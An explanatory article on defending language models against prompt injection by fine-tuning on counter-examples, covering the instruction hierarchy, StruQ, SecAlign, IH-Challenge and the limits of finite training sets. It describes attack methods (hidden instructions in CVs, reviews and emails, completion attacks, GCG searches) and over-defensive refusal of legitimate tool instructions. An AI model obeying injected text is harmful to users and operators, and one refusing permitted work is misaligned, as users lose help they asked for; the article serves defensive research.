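# Training language models against prompt injection with counter-examples, and the gaps that a finite set leaves

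## How prompt injection works and why training is used against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions in text from a less trusted source, such as a user, a web page or an email, to make the model abandon the instructions of a more trusted one, usually the company that runs the application. One common defence is to train the model on examples of the attack, each paired with a response that ignores the injected instruction. Researchers disagree about how well this protects a model against attacks unlike the examples.

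The term "prompt injection" first appeared in a tweet in May 2022 and caught on that September, when Willison (2022) independently proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published several examples that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. In the simplest one, Goodside prompted GPT-3 to translate the following text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a joke phrase, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that the model must not follow them. GPT-3 still output the joke phrase.

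### Direct and indirect injection

The translation case is a *direct* injection because the attack is in the user's own message. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example of a user who misuses a translation service.

In an *indirect* injection, the attack is in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it. In an indirect injection like this one, an outsider attacks the user, whereas in a direct injection the user attacks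 the operator of the application.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak is an attempt to get content that the model's safety training rules out, such as spam or misinformation. Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often conflicts with no earlier instruction, whereas an injection by definition sets one party's instructions against another's. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted source.

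### One sequence of tokens

Although a chat window shows messages separately, the software joins them into a single prompt before the model receives anything, as Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains. The prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It contains the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the conversation), the user's message and any retrieved web page, with special tokens marking where each message begins or ends.

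Those markers are conventions that vary between models. *Chat templates*, in Hugging Face's documentation for a software library that runs such models, compares two chat models made from the same base model. One uses tags around the user's text, and the other uses a role name before each message. Each model performs badly with the wrong markers because it learned in training what its own markers mean. If the marker that opens the model's reply is missing, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

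A conventional language model has no built-in mechanism for separating instructions from data. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) stress in *ASIDE* that a token gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document, so the model has to work out which it is from context. The model then computes its output from a weighted mixture of everything earlier in the sequence, including untrusted text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) observe in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a model that gave untrusted text no weight would be useless, because it could not answer a question about a document.

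Older kinds of software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and the database executes it. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but in April 2023 he said that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Marking off untrusted text and labelling it as data helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such measures "do not create a hard security boundary".

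Zverev and colleagues tried a modest change to the architecture to separate instructions from data. Their method applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the application has classed as data. The model can then distinguish instructions from data at the first layer, and an attacker cannot forge the difference by typing a marker. They fine-tuned several models with this change on ordinary tasks, with no attacks in the training data. The models became harder to inject, but some attacks still worked. On one test of indirect injection, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. The rotation marks which tokens are data, but the later layers still have to learn what to do with that information, so Pant and colleagues seem too generous when they cite the method as exactly the kind of separation their own theory calls for.

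### The instruction hierarchy

If the format does not settle whose instructions count, a separate rule is needed. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks messages by role, with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added a developer role for companies that build applications on its models, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the document that sets out how its models should behave, calls this the chain of command.

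Under this rule, a model should still follow some instructions from lower roles. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales bot, the bot should speak Spanish when a user asks it to, but it should not sell a car for a dollar when told to. Wallace and colleagues state that a model that never followed instructions from lower roles would resist injection but be of little use.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper on an OpenAI training dataset, turn the rule into a procedure on sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in descending order of trust, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

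- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role's instructions narrow the set of permitted responses, but instructions that would rule out every remaining response have no effect.

Suppose a system prompt tells a shop's bot never to reveal the PIN 1234. The procedure starts with every possible response and discards those that contain the PIN. There is no developer message, so it turns next to the user's message, which asks for the PIN. Every response that would satisfy this request has already been discarded, so the intersection is empty. The procedure therefore ignores the request and still permits any response without the PIN. If the user had asked for the shop's opening hours in Spanish instead, the procedure would have narrowed the set to Spanish replies that give the hours and don't reveal the PIN.

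The final set contains all the allowed responses, including unhelpful ones. For example, a bare refusal and an irrelevant reply would both keep the PIN secret. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a user begs for the solution to an equation. In the better response, the tutor factors the equation and asks the user for the next step. Refusing would also have obeyed the developer, but it wouldn't have taught the user anything.

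The procedure also covers some jailbreaks. When an operator writes a safety policy into the system prompt, no response can satisfy both that policy and a request for forbidden content, so the intersection is empty, as it was for the PIN.

Taken literally, the formula sometimes gives odd results. If the user asks for the PIN *and* for a reply in Spanish, the two requests form a single set Cᵢ, the intersection is empty, and the formula drops the harmless request for Spanish along with the request for the PIN. Guo and colleagues' own explanation, that the model should ignore the *conflicting* instructions, is more sensible here than their formula. Tools raise a more serious problem. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to add a link to some site. No higher-priority instruction mentions links, so the intersection is not empty, and by the formula the response must include the link. Wallace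 and colleagues avoid this by treating any instruction found during browsing or tool use as one to ignore. Their reading is safer for indirect injection, since a user who asks for a summary of a page wants its information and has not agreed to follow instructions in it.

### Training the rule into the model

The hierarchy describes how the model should behave, but no component of the model calculates these sets and blocks responses outside them, so developers need a way to make the model follow it.

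Developers usually use *fine-tuning* to train models against prompt injection. They first train a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers to make the desired responses more probable. This is how a base model becomes a chat model and learns what the role markers mean, so it makes sense to use the same method to teach it that text after a tool marker carries no authority.

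To train a model against prompt injection, developers write *counter-examples*, which are training examples that contain an injected instruction and whose correct response ignores it. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on such examples in 2024, and Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles in 2026.

Fine-tuning does not require the operator to rebuild the application, and a trained model can in principle judge an instruction by its source and by whether it conflicts with a higher-priority one. A filter that blocks known attack phrases cannot do that, and David C warns against relying on such a filter because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. He is not much more hopeful about training. In his view, training, attack detection and marking text as data all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently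 have one.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the injection achieves its goal. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester has 100 emails, each with a different injection, and tries each one ten times. If five of the emails succeed once each, the rate is 0.5% of attempts (5 in 1,000) but 5% of test cases (5 in 100). Some papers instead report how often the model resists, as Guo and colleagues do with robustness, the share of prompts for which the response still satisfies the most trusted instructions. Either kind of figure covers only the attacks that were tested and is little guide to attacks that nobody thought of.

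### The argument against relying on training

The case against treating this kind of training as security has four premises:

1. The training set is finite, and nobody can list all possible injections.
2. What a model learns from the set does not reliably extend to attacks unlike those in it.
3. The attacker chooses an attack after training is done, and can search for one that works.
4. One success can do the harm, and the attacker can reuse it.

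**Conclusion:** training lowers the failure rate without closing the holes. (A *hole* is an input, or a family of inputs, on which the defence fails often enough for an attacker to use.)

Few people would dispute the first premise, which Pant and colleagues state formally. There are infinitely many ways, or at least far too many to train on, to reword, translate or reformat a piece of untrusted text without changing its meaning, and correct behaviour on a finite sample of them does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. The same is true of everything a model learns from examples, and models do translate sentences that were never in their training data. In their main proof, Pant and colleagues go further and conclude that the defence fails on some unseen wording. That does not follow, because a model may still respond correctly to an unseen wording even if nothing guarantees that it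 will.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model might resist an injection. It might recognise that the text came from a tool and so has no authority, however the attack is phrased, or it might only recognise attacks that are familiar from training, in which case unfamiliar ones get through. They think current defences rely mostly on familiarity. However, both Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's later work report that trained models improved on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The two findings are compatible, because the second premise is only that such improvement is unreliable. But the argument would fail if training could get a model to apply the hierarchy itself, whatever the wording of the attack.

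The third premise is that a developer has to settle on the training examples before release, while an attacker can try things on the released model, see what happens and revise. Guo and colleagues do some of this search early by having an attacking model probe the model during training, though attackers can still search again after release. However, David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and an operator who logs failed tool calls might notice those attempts.

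How much the fourth premise matters depends on what the model can do. At worst, Goodside's translation prompt produced a silly phrase instead of a French sentence. Wallace and colleagues imagine an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages, and a single incoming email that gets it to forward the entire inbox to a stranger. Even if the assistant had ignored a thousand such emails before, the stranger would still have the messages and could send the same text to the assistant's other users.

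## What a counter-example contains

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. A customer asks what reviewers think of a kettle, and the assistant fetches a review. The reviewer wrote that the kettle boils quickly but the lid sticks, then added a sentence telling any AI assistant to recommend a rival shop. A counter-example based on this case has four parts:

- a trusted instruction: the customer's request for the reviewers' opinion
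- a slot for untrusted text: the tool result that holds the review
- an injected instruction in that slot: the sentence about the rival shop
- a correct response: "The reviewer says that it boils quickly but the lid sticks."

In a counter-example for direct injection, the customer's message would be the untrusted slot and the shop's system prompt would be the trusted instruction. Some training methods also need a wrong response for comparison, such as one that recommends the rival shop.

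The correct response does not obey the injected instruction, but whether it should include the instruction's text depends on the task. A summary of the kettle's merits should leave out the sentence about the rival shop. If the customer had asked for a Spanish translation of the review, the correct response would translate that sentence too, because the translation would be incomplete without it.

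### The first training sets

In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe experiments they ran in 2022 on GPT-3 and similar models. They put tags around the user's text and fine-tuned the models on prompts paired with correct completions, to teach them not to follow instructions between the tags. The examples covered translation, grammar correction, sentiment analysis and summarisation. In one grammar-correction example, the user's text included an order to print an offensive phrase, and the correct completion was the whole text, including the order, with better grammar.

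Sandoval and colleagues attacked three of the smaller GPT-3 models before and after fine-tuning. Attacks that tried to make the model print a chosen phrase succeeded in 26% of test cases on Ada, 31% on Babbage and 18% on Curie before fine-tuning, and in none afterward. Attacks that tried to extract the prompt worked on only one of the three, Ada, where the success rate was 2.86% both before and after fine-tuning. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, was too expensive to fine-tune.

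The zeros are weak evidence of general resistance, because the training example with the offensive phrase is the same kind of attack as the ones in the test, and the models may have learned to resist only that kind. In their 2025 commentary, Sandoval and colleagues accept that the method generalises poorly to new attack patterns and call their earlier belief that fine-tuning could fix the problem "overly optimistic".

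Wallace and colleagues built a more varied set in 2024, mostly by having language models write it. For lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow, they used *context synthesis*. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and the parts are split across messages of different rank. The model being trained learns to respond as if the system prompt had contained the whole request. In the shop's case, the system prompt might ask for summaries of reviews and the customer for Spanish, so the correct response is a summary in Spanish.

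For conflicts they did the opposite, which they call *context ignorance*. The model learns to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Let M(s, d) be the model's answer to the trusted instruction s with the text d, and let d + z be the same text with an injected instruction z. Then:

correct response to (s, d + z) = M(s, d)

In the kettle example, a developer would run the assistant on the clean review, save the answer, insert the sentence about the rival shop into the review, and use the saved answer as the correct response to the altered review. Nobody has to write that response by hand. It is the same for every z, so the training favours an answer that the attacker's text does not affect.

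The formula doesn't suit tasks like translation, where the model has to process the injected text as well. For these, Wallace and colleagues temporarily added a warning to the system prompt to treat any instructions in the text as data. They saved the model's responses, used GPT-4 to discard those in which the injection had worked, and trained the model on the rest without the warning. In one example, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage contains an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct response lists the verbs in that instruction.

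Sometimes ignoring the instruction leaves nothing to answer, as when the user's whole message tells the model to adopt a new persona. The model should then refuse. To protect system prompts, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to act as if it could not see its own, which can teach it something odd. In one example, a user asks what the first message in the chat was, and the model replies that the user's message was the first, which is false if the system prompt counts as a message.

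The counter-examples for indirect injection were built from existing examples of a model browsing the web. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, inserted instructions into the search results and received a reward when it confused the target model. The correct response was the answer from before the insertion.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on all this and compared it with a similarly fine-tuned model that had seen no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose on all the main tests, by up to 63%. They had also kept some attacks out of training:

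- jailbreaks
- injections in the results of tools other than the browser
- attempts to extract passwords from the system prompt

Robustness against these held-out attacks rose by up to 34%. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy.

Their evidence for that is mixed. The injections in the other tools' results came from the same attacking model they had used for training data, so that test changed where the attack appeared more than how it was written. In the jailbreak tests, the jailbreak was in the system message, the role the model should trust most. The model should still refuse to help with something dangerous, but the ranking of roles can't be the reason it does. The training may instead have made the model warier of suspicious text in general. Wallace and colleagues thought that powerful adversarial attacks would probably still work.

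### Correct responses computed by code

When a language model writes the target responses, some of them will be wrong. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of example for which a short program can compute the correct response instead.

They divide a task into a goal and its constraints. In a request to summarise a review in three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the number of bullet points is a constraint. A lower-ranked instruction might conflict with the constraint by demanding five bullet points, or with the goal by demanding a different task altogether. Chen and colleagues found no conflicts between two goals in two recent training sets, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite. (The older set from Wallace and colleagues does seem to have them, since the greeting bot is one.)

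To make such conflicts, they collected 99 text-processing instructions, each with a Python function that carries it out. They then put one instruction in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so that each tells the model to process the message that contains the other. Let s be the system prompt and u the user's message, and let T and T′ be the operations that s and u ask for. Then:

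- correct response = T(u)
- wrong response = T′(s)

Suppose the shop's system prompt tells the assistant to put the customer's message inside a pair of tags, and the customer's message tells it to swap capital and small letters in the system prompt. The correct response is the customer's message, word for word, inside the tags, and the wrong one is the system prompt with its capital and small letters swapped. Running the two functions produces both responses, and neither is open to dispute.

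The 99 instructions give 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs. Chen and colleagues removed 156 pairs with an empty response and two with identical responses, leaving 9,544 examples. They used these to train two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, to prefer the correct response to the wrong one.

No real shop would want an assistant that does this, but the training helped on much more realistic tests. Chen and colleagues measured *conflict resistance*, which is a model's performance on a task with a conflicting instruction divided by its performance without one. Averaged over four benchmarks, conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Adding the new examples to 6,306 from HieraSuite raised it by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma, compared with training on the HieraSuite examples alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts hardly changed.

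Some of the training may just have taught the models to edit text carefully. Before training, Qwen gave exactly the correct response in only 19.8% of cases. When its response matched neither instruction, it had usually attempted the right task but made mistakes. But better editing can't explain why the models also improved at ignoring instructions in tool results. All the tests were static, so the gains might not hold up against an adaptive attack.

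### Harmless look-alikes

If every example in a set is an injection, a model can get them all right by never following anything in the untrusted slot. Developers therefore add harmless look-alikes, which resemble injections but contain a lower-ranked instruction that the model should follow. For example, a customer might write, "Forget the reviews, just tell me if it comes in red." This sounds like an attempt to override an instruction, but the system prompt doesn't forbid the request, so the correct response answers the question about colour.

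Wallace and colleagues included some harmless requests that resemble attacks. The model should refuse a user who demands the system prompt, but it should answer one who asks whether it has a browser. Their model still did somewhat worse on borderline requests like these after training.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) adds 2,000 benign-looking pairs to the training data for a five-level hierarchy. Its test also includes a look-alike for each conflict, a prompt that is identical except that compatible content replaces the attack. If a model resists the attack but also refuses the look-alike, it has probably not recognised the conflict.

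Chen and colleagues trained only on examples that contained conflicts. In a few categories, conflict resistance went above 100%, meaning that the model did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. They regard this as over-defence and conclude that a training set also needs examples without conflicts.

The look-alikes also have to appear in tool results, because a model that learns to follow harmless requests from users may still ignore harmless instructions from tools. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a rival training method, gives an example in which a user tells an agent to change a password without stopping for help. The original model fetches the verification code with its tools and completes the change. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code. The paper attributes this to training that gives a strong signal against following injected instructions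 in tool results and a much weaker signal for following legitimate ones.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, so their training data had no examples of web page instructions that the model should follow. Yet they say that the model should ideally follow a page's invitation to click for a match score.

### Hard cases

The kettle review is easy to label because a customer who asks for opinions doesn't want to be sent to a rival shop. But suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to carry out the steps in a supplier's email. The steps are instructions in untrusted text, but ignoring them would be wrong because the manager asked for them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a document with a line about sending a completed report to an address. The line is content to report if the user wants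 a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to follow the document's instructions.

But the manager's permission has limits. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now also tells readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. OpenAI says the assistant should stop and ask the user. Chang and colleagues similarly hold that an instruction is not authorised just because its source is trusted, since the user's task and the system's policy still set limits.

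Translation seems simpler. If a review contains a command, the assistant should translate the command. Before Chen and colleagues trained it, Qwen answered a question embedded in the text it was translating. After training, it translated the question. But users often paste other people's text into their own messages, and the role marker then attributes all of it to the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article and asks for an email about it. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's mailbox and forward the results to a stranger. In the better response, the assistant drafts the email and asks whether the user really meant the last line.

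Software projects usually come with a README, a file that explains the project and often how to install it. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen on a request to analyse a project whose README included an instruction to run an installation command. The original model tried to run it. The trained model summarised the project and asked before running anything. But if the user had asked for help getting the project to work, running the command might have been what they wanted.

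A tool result can also change the plan for good reasons. Suppose the customer tells the assistant to buy the kettle, and the checkout page has an instruction to log in first. The assistant can't complete the purchase without following it. Li, Wen and colleagues (*AgentDyn*, 2026) believe that most instructions in real third-party content are harmless and useful like this one. They wrote 60 tasks that an agent can only complete by following at least one such instruction and adjusting its plan. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require replanning. They add that the position of an instruction matters. A request to log in is credible on the shop's checkout page but suspicious in a customer review.

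The correct label depends on what the trusted party wanted, and often on where the text came from, so the same injected words can need opposite labels in two examples. This is manageable if the rest of the prompt shows which label is right, but sometimes it doesn't.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if that is true. The honest email and the forged one can be identical, so a developer has to give them the same label. Suppose nine in ten such emails are honest. Training the agent to pay gives the wrong result in only one case in ten, but an attacker can send that kind of email at any time. Training it not to pay stops the attacker but also rejects all the honest claims.

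Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They argue this informally and assume that the agent cannot check the claim. An agent that could look up the approval, or ask the head of department, would not need to guess. A developer could therefore make "ask first" the correct response, as OpenAI does for the altered wiki. But OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything.

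Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also wrote 4,200 pairs of emails to test whether models respect the limits of what a user has asked for. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, and in the other, the sender says only that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had asked for a reply, Llama-3.3-70B correctly sent one in over 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, it wrongly replied to 54% of the emails with the claim of authority and 50% of the others. A version trained with SecAlign, a method that uses counter-examples, wrongly replied to 88% and 85%.

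Even here, someone could dispute the labels. The system prompt allowed the assistant to act on requests that fitted *verifiable* company policy, and some of the emails cited a company policy. The assistant couldn't verify it, so sending nothing seems the better label, but if the policy was real, the sender had a fair complaint.

### Refusal training, filters and reminders

Refusal training also fine-tunes a model on unwanted requests, but it teaches the model to decline them because of their content, whoever makes them. Recommending another shop is harmless, so the sentence in the kettle review is a problem only because the reviewer has no authority over the assistant. If the assistant refused to answer, the customer would needlessly lose the summary. In the data from Wallace and colleagues, refusing is correct only when the model can't do the trusted task any other way, or when the user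 wants something secret.

An input filter is a separate program that checks text before it reaches the main model, which is left unchanged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, includes language-model filters that must label each text "malicious" or "benign". A filter that receives only the email has no access to the user's request, which is a serious handicap in the hard cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two of Meta's filters could identify which of their emails claimed authority. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59.

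Filters can also block the instructions that an agent needs. Without any defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks that Li and colleagues wrote. Even when there was no attack, it completed none of them with one filter and 10% with another. A third filter did no harm without an attack, but under attack it cut the share of completed tasks to 21%, because it discarded the whole tool result whenever it detected an injection.

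A reminder is text that the application adds to the prompt. In *INFUSE*, the application puts the user's task in brackets and repeats after every tool result that only the bracketed task counts. A reminder requires no training, but it is in the same text sequence as the attack. Li and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after each tool call reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o only from 38% to 31% of test cases. Wallace and colleagues found that a system message setting out the whole hierarchy protected the model much less than training did, although using both sometimes worked best.

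## How models are trained on counter-examples

Training a model on a counter-example requires a training signal, a number that shows whether a change to the model's weights (its internal numbers) improved or worsened its behaviour. Developers have used four kinds of signal against prompt injection, and the kettle example illustrates all four. Let x be the full prompt, including the customer's question and the altered review. Let y⁺ be the correct summary of the review, and y⁻ a response that recommends the rival shop.

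### Supervised fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of a given correct response. Training makes the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log p(y⁺ | x)

Here p(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with exactly y⁺. The model writes one token at a time, so this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the summary. Suppose the model gives y⁺ a probability of 0.2 before training, y⁻ 0.6, and all other responses together 0.2. (Real probabilities for a whole sentence are much smaller.) The loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability of y⁺ to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.92.

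In 2022, Sandoval and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on correct completions. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined supervised fine-tuning with a stricter prompt format. An application that uses StruQ sends the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately to a front end, an ordinary program that assembles the prompt. The front end marks the boundaries with delimiters made of reserved tokens and deletes any text in the data that would become one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter can join the text on either side into another. An attacker can still type text that resembles a delimiter but can't insert a real one.

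The training examples come from an ordinary set of instructions and responses:

- Half of them stay as they are, so that the model remains useful.
- In a quarter, the instruction from another, randomly chosen example follows the data.
- In the last quarter, fake delimiters and a fake answer come before that extra instruction, as if the model had finished its first task and received a second one. This is called a *completion attack*.

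Examples with no data part also stay unchanged. The correct response is always the original example's response, so nobody needs to write attacks or new responses.

Chen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on 208 prompts. Most of the injections were instructions to print a fixed phrase. The strongest hand-written attack succeeded in 96% of test cases on both models without the defence, but no hand-written attack succeeded in more than 2% with it, even when the attacker used delimiters that closely resembled the real ones. The quality of the models' ordinary responses barely changed.

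StruQ did much worse against *optimised* attacks, in which a program searches for an injection that works on one particular prompt. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a language model writes injections and revises them. StruQ cut this attack's success rate from 97% to 9% of test cases on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target model's weights to calculate which tokens to add to an injection, and the result is usually gibberish. GCG still succeeded in 58% of test cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%.

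Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training set. StruQ's simulated injections are unrelated to the trusted task, whereas 68% of those that Tree of Attacks produced against the trained models were closely related to it in meaning. This explanation is plausible for Tree of Attacks but harder to apply to GCG, because nobody can interpret the strings that GCG adds.

### Preference optimisation

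Two of the same researchers, with a new team, then argued that the loss itself was at fault. The StruQ loss contains y⁺ but not y⁻. In the kettle example, the probability of the summary rose from 0.2 to 0.4, but that increase could have come entirely from responses other than the summary and the rival shop recommendation. The loss would have fallen, but the model would still recommend the rival shop 60% of the time.

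*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) contrasts language models with image classifiers. In a classifier with only a few labels, raising the probability of the right label generally lowers the probabilities of the wrong ones. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different responses of length L, so raising the probability of one response has little effect on most of the others.

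The obvious remedy is to add a second term that lowers the probability of y⁻:

L = log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x)

This loss has no lower limit, because training can always push p(y⁻ | x) closer to zero, and earlier work had found that models trained on it become incoherent. SecAlign instead uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of responses:

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

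In this formula, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable a response has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It flattens out, so widening an already wide gap between the two responses lowers the loss only slightly. The constant β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a given change.

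At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, both fractions are 1, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. If the probability of the summary doubles to 0.4 while the probability of recommending the rival shop stays at 0.6, the loss falls only to 0.659. If the probability of recommending the rival shop also drops to 0.06, the loss falls to 0.555. So training now favours changes that make the wrong response less likely.

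The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so in principle it could also fall if both became less likely, as long as the wrong response, y⁻, did so faster. That did not happen in SecAlign's experiments. On Llama-7B, the correct response was no less likely than before, while the average log probability of the wrong response fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign.

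Producing the wrong responses takes no extra work either, because when SecAlign adds another example's instruction to the data, it uses that example's correct response as the wrong response (y⁻). In 90% of the training examples, the extra instruction follows the data, and the other 10% are completion attacks.

Chen and colleagues compared both methods on two models that had already received commercial instruction training. Each success rate below is the share of test cases in which the strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded.

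| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign also stopped every hand-written attack, and the models' ordinary responses were as good as before. With a fifth of the training data, it still did better than StruQ with all of it.

However, the two papers counted successes differently. StruQ counted an attack as successful if the model obeyed the injection and printed the phrase anywhere in its response, while SecAlign required the response to begin with the phrase. Under SecAlign's criterion, a model that answered the trusted question first and then obeyed the injection would have passed. The table uses this criterion for all three columns, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the low rates may leave out some responses that obeyed the injection later on.

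Another of their tests, on the SEP benchmark, does not have this problem. SEP has 9,100 prompts, each with a different injected task, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the attack had worked. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, a hand-written attack succeeded in 39.5% to 64.0% of test cases without a defence, depending on its position in the data, and in 3.6% to 11.0% with SecAlign. It succeeded most often at the start of the data, whereas the training set always had injections at the end. The success rates with StruQ were even lower, at most 2.1%, but largely because the model often failed to do the trusted task as well.

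Chen and colleagues also tested whether models would rewrite instructions more clearly when asked, rather than follow them. In a sample of 50 instructions, the original model treated 16% as text to rewrite, and the SecAlign model treated 52% that way. Training had helped with a task that the counter-examples did not contain, though the SecAlign model still got about half of the instructions wrong.

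### Where the attacks come from

StruQ and SecAlign use attacks that somebody designed before training began. Classical *adversarial training*, which researchers developed for image classifiers, makes them during training, to defeat the model as it currently is. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner step searches for the altered input x′ on which the model does worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights to do better on it. SecAlign replaces the inner step with its two simple templates because Chen and colleagues judged that a real search needed too much computation. A search with GCG takes more than half an hour per example, and they estimated that running it during training would take thousands of GPU hours even for their small dataset.

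A language model can do the search for attacks more efficiently, and Wallace and colleagues used one this way for browsing. OpenAI's IH-Challenge includes such a search in every training step and scores whatever the model writes instead of using a fixed pair of responses.

### Reinforcement learning with a grader

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If r(y) is the score of response y, training raises the average

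J = E[ r(y) ], over responses y that the model writes to x

In a common form of the method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each one gets an *advantage*:

A(y) = r(y) − average score of the group

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others, in proportion to its size.

A simple program can't tell whether a summary of a kettle review is faithful, but it can check whether the summary follows a system prompt that forbids any mention of the rival shop. A few lines of Python can search a response for the rival's name and return 0 if it appears and 1 if it doesn't. If the model writes four responses and one contains the name, the average score is 0.75. The three acceptable responses each get an advantage of +0.25, and the one that obeyed the reviewer gets −0.75.

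In March 2026, OpenAI described three problems with this approach that it had tried to avoid in designing IH-Challenge. A model may fail a task only because the task is hard, which would teach it nothing about whose instructions count. A grader may be wrong, and the model may find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

To deal with the first problem, Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple and prevented attackers from complicating them. Otherwise, an attacker could win by turning a small counting exercise into one with thousands of words.

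For the second, they used Python graders instead of a language model. In one of their examples of a language model judging badly, the system prompt told the defending model to label text as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and a lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter at the start of the label. The model correctly wrote "positive", but the judge marked this as a win for the attacker. A Python grader checks only whether the response satisfies the higher-ranked instruction, so it works whatever the attacker writes.

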